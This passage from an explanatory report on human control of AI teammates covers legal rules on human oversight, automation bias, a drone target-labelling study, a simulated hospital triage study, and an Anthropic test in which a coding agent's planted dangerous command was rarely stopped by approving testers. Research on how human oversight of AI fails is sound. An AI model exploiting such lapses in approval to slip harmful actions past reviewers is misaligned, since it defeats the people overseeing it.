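| Does a person have to approve each action? | Generally not; for some biometric identifications, two people must confirm the result separately | Not in every case |
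| Timing | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 |

Both sets of rules allow teaming but don't require it. The powers listed in Article 14 are mostly forms of negative control. An employer that used an AI agent as a teammate in hiring would still have to ensure that someone could override and stop it. The directive emphasizes judgment more, which commanders can exercise partly in advance when they decide where and when to use a weapon. The coding agent in the payment example probably falls outside both sets of rules, so the company would have to set its own.

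Being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the context in which people use it. A hiring manager may know that she tends to accept an AI system's ranking of applicants and still accept it when she has 300 applications to process by evening.

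### Approving a drone's decisions or correcting them afterwards

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four ways of dividing decisions between a person and four simulated drones. They analysed results from 41 participants, who each flew a five-minute mission under every condition, in varying order. The drones photographed soldiers, and the team had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy.

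In the manual condition, the drones found soldiers but did not label them. In the advice condition, they suggested a label, and in the consent condition, they filled one in for the participant to confirm or change. In what the researchers called the veto condition, the drones labelled soldiers without waiting for approval, and the participant could correct the labels afterwards. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale. A real veto, at level 6, would let the participant stop the action before it happened.

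| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the ten-level scale | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets in the consent and veto conditions than in the other two, with less stress and a lower workload. These three measures cover performance and how the participants felt, and consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of them. The measures alone might therefore give no reason to prefer one to the other.

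The experiment also measured control more directly, by counting how often participants corrected the drones' mistakes. On each mission, the drones missed two targets, and in every condition except manual they also mislabelled two. In the veto condition, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. So performance stayed high while people caught fewer of the drones' mistakes. The paper reports no significance test for these counts and is inconsistent about whether people corrected more labels under advice or under consent.

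By a rough calculation, participants in the veto condition corrected about one in four of the drones' mistakes on balance. The drones missed two of the 26 targets and mislabelled two, so by themselves they would get 22 right, or about 85%. If the scores in the table count all 26 targets, the veto condition's 88.5% means 23 right. The researchers had said that the drones were about 90% reliable, so participants knew there would be mistakes but still did not find most of them.

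The level of autonomy had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the drones, so a survey of trust would not have shown the difference in how many mistakes they corrected.

### Measuring control in a simulated hospital

Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to measure meaningful human control itself in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. In February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 21 people without medical training played a doctor in an overloaded hospital. They sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. With only three intensive care beds and six ward beds, they could not give every patient the care the guidelines recommended.

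Each participant first worked alone and then, in random order, with three kinds of AI agent. One agent gave information and advice, and the participant made the decisions. Another handled the patients the participant assigned to it. The third received instructions beforehand and decided about every patient by itself. The researchers divided control into three components.

| Component | How they measured it | Result |
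|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Participants rated their control and how content they were with a sample of decisions | No significant difference between conditions |
| Normative control | A medical expert judged which decisions followed the ethical guidelines | 54% did overall; the share was highest when person and agent divided the patients |
| Moral control | The researchers compared decisions with the participant's own views on age, gender, marital status and profession | No detectable relationship in any condition |

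Surprisingly, participants did not feel significantly less in control when the agent made every decision than when they made every decision themselves. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using people's own impressions as evidence that they are in control. Participants did report a lighter moral burden and liked the task less when the agent decided alone.

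The results for normative control favour teaming more. When people and agents divided the patients between them, they followed the guidelines significantly more often than people working alone, people with an adviser, or the agent working alone. The participants chose which patients to hand over, so this is some evidence for flexible task allocation. Part of the improvement over working alone could come from practice, because everyone worked alone first, but practice can't easily explain the differences among the three kinds of agent.

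Following guidelines is still an indirect measure of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues call it weak evidence, because a team can comply by coincidence. An agent programmed with the guidelines can also comply without anyone controlling it. And some participants broke the guidelines deliberately, sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone who might need it more. This counted against them, even though control is supposed to make such considered human decisions possible.

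The measure of moral control failed to detect anything. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questions about values were too abstract to reveal what people would care about when facing a particular patient. The result is therefore no evidence that any of the designs helped participants act on their values or prevented them from doing so.

### How often researchers test control

Few studies of teaming focus on control. Kargarnovin and colleagues sorted their 104 studies by the main aspect each examined. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15. Only eight mainly concerned autonomy, a category that includes who has control, when people hand it over and how often they override the machine. Another five mainly concerned ethics, including responsibility. Other studies may have measured control secondarily, so these counts probably understate the evidence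 on control. They still support Tsamados and colleagues' admission that the field has mostly pursued performance.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is a more direct test because it recorded whether people stopped a harmful action. Few testers did, which is strong evidence against relying on approval alone, at least for long coding sessions. But the testers reviewed the agent's requests one at a time and had not helped plan its work. A programmer who had agreed beforehand which files and commands the agent would need might have been more likely to notice one that didn't belong.
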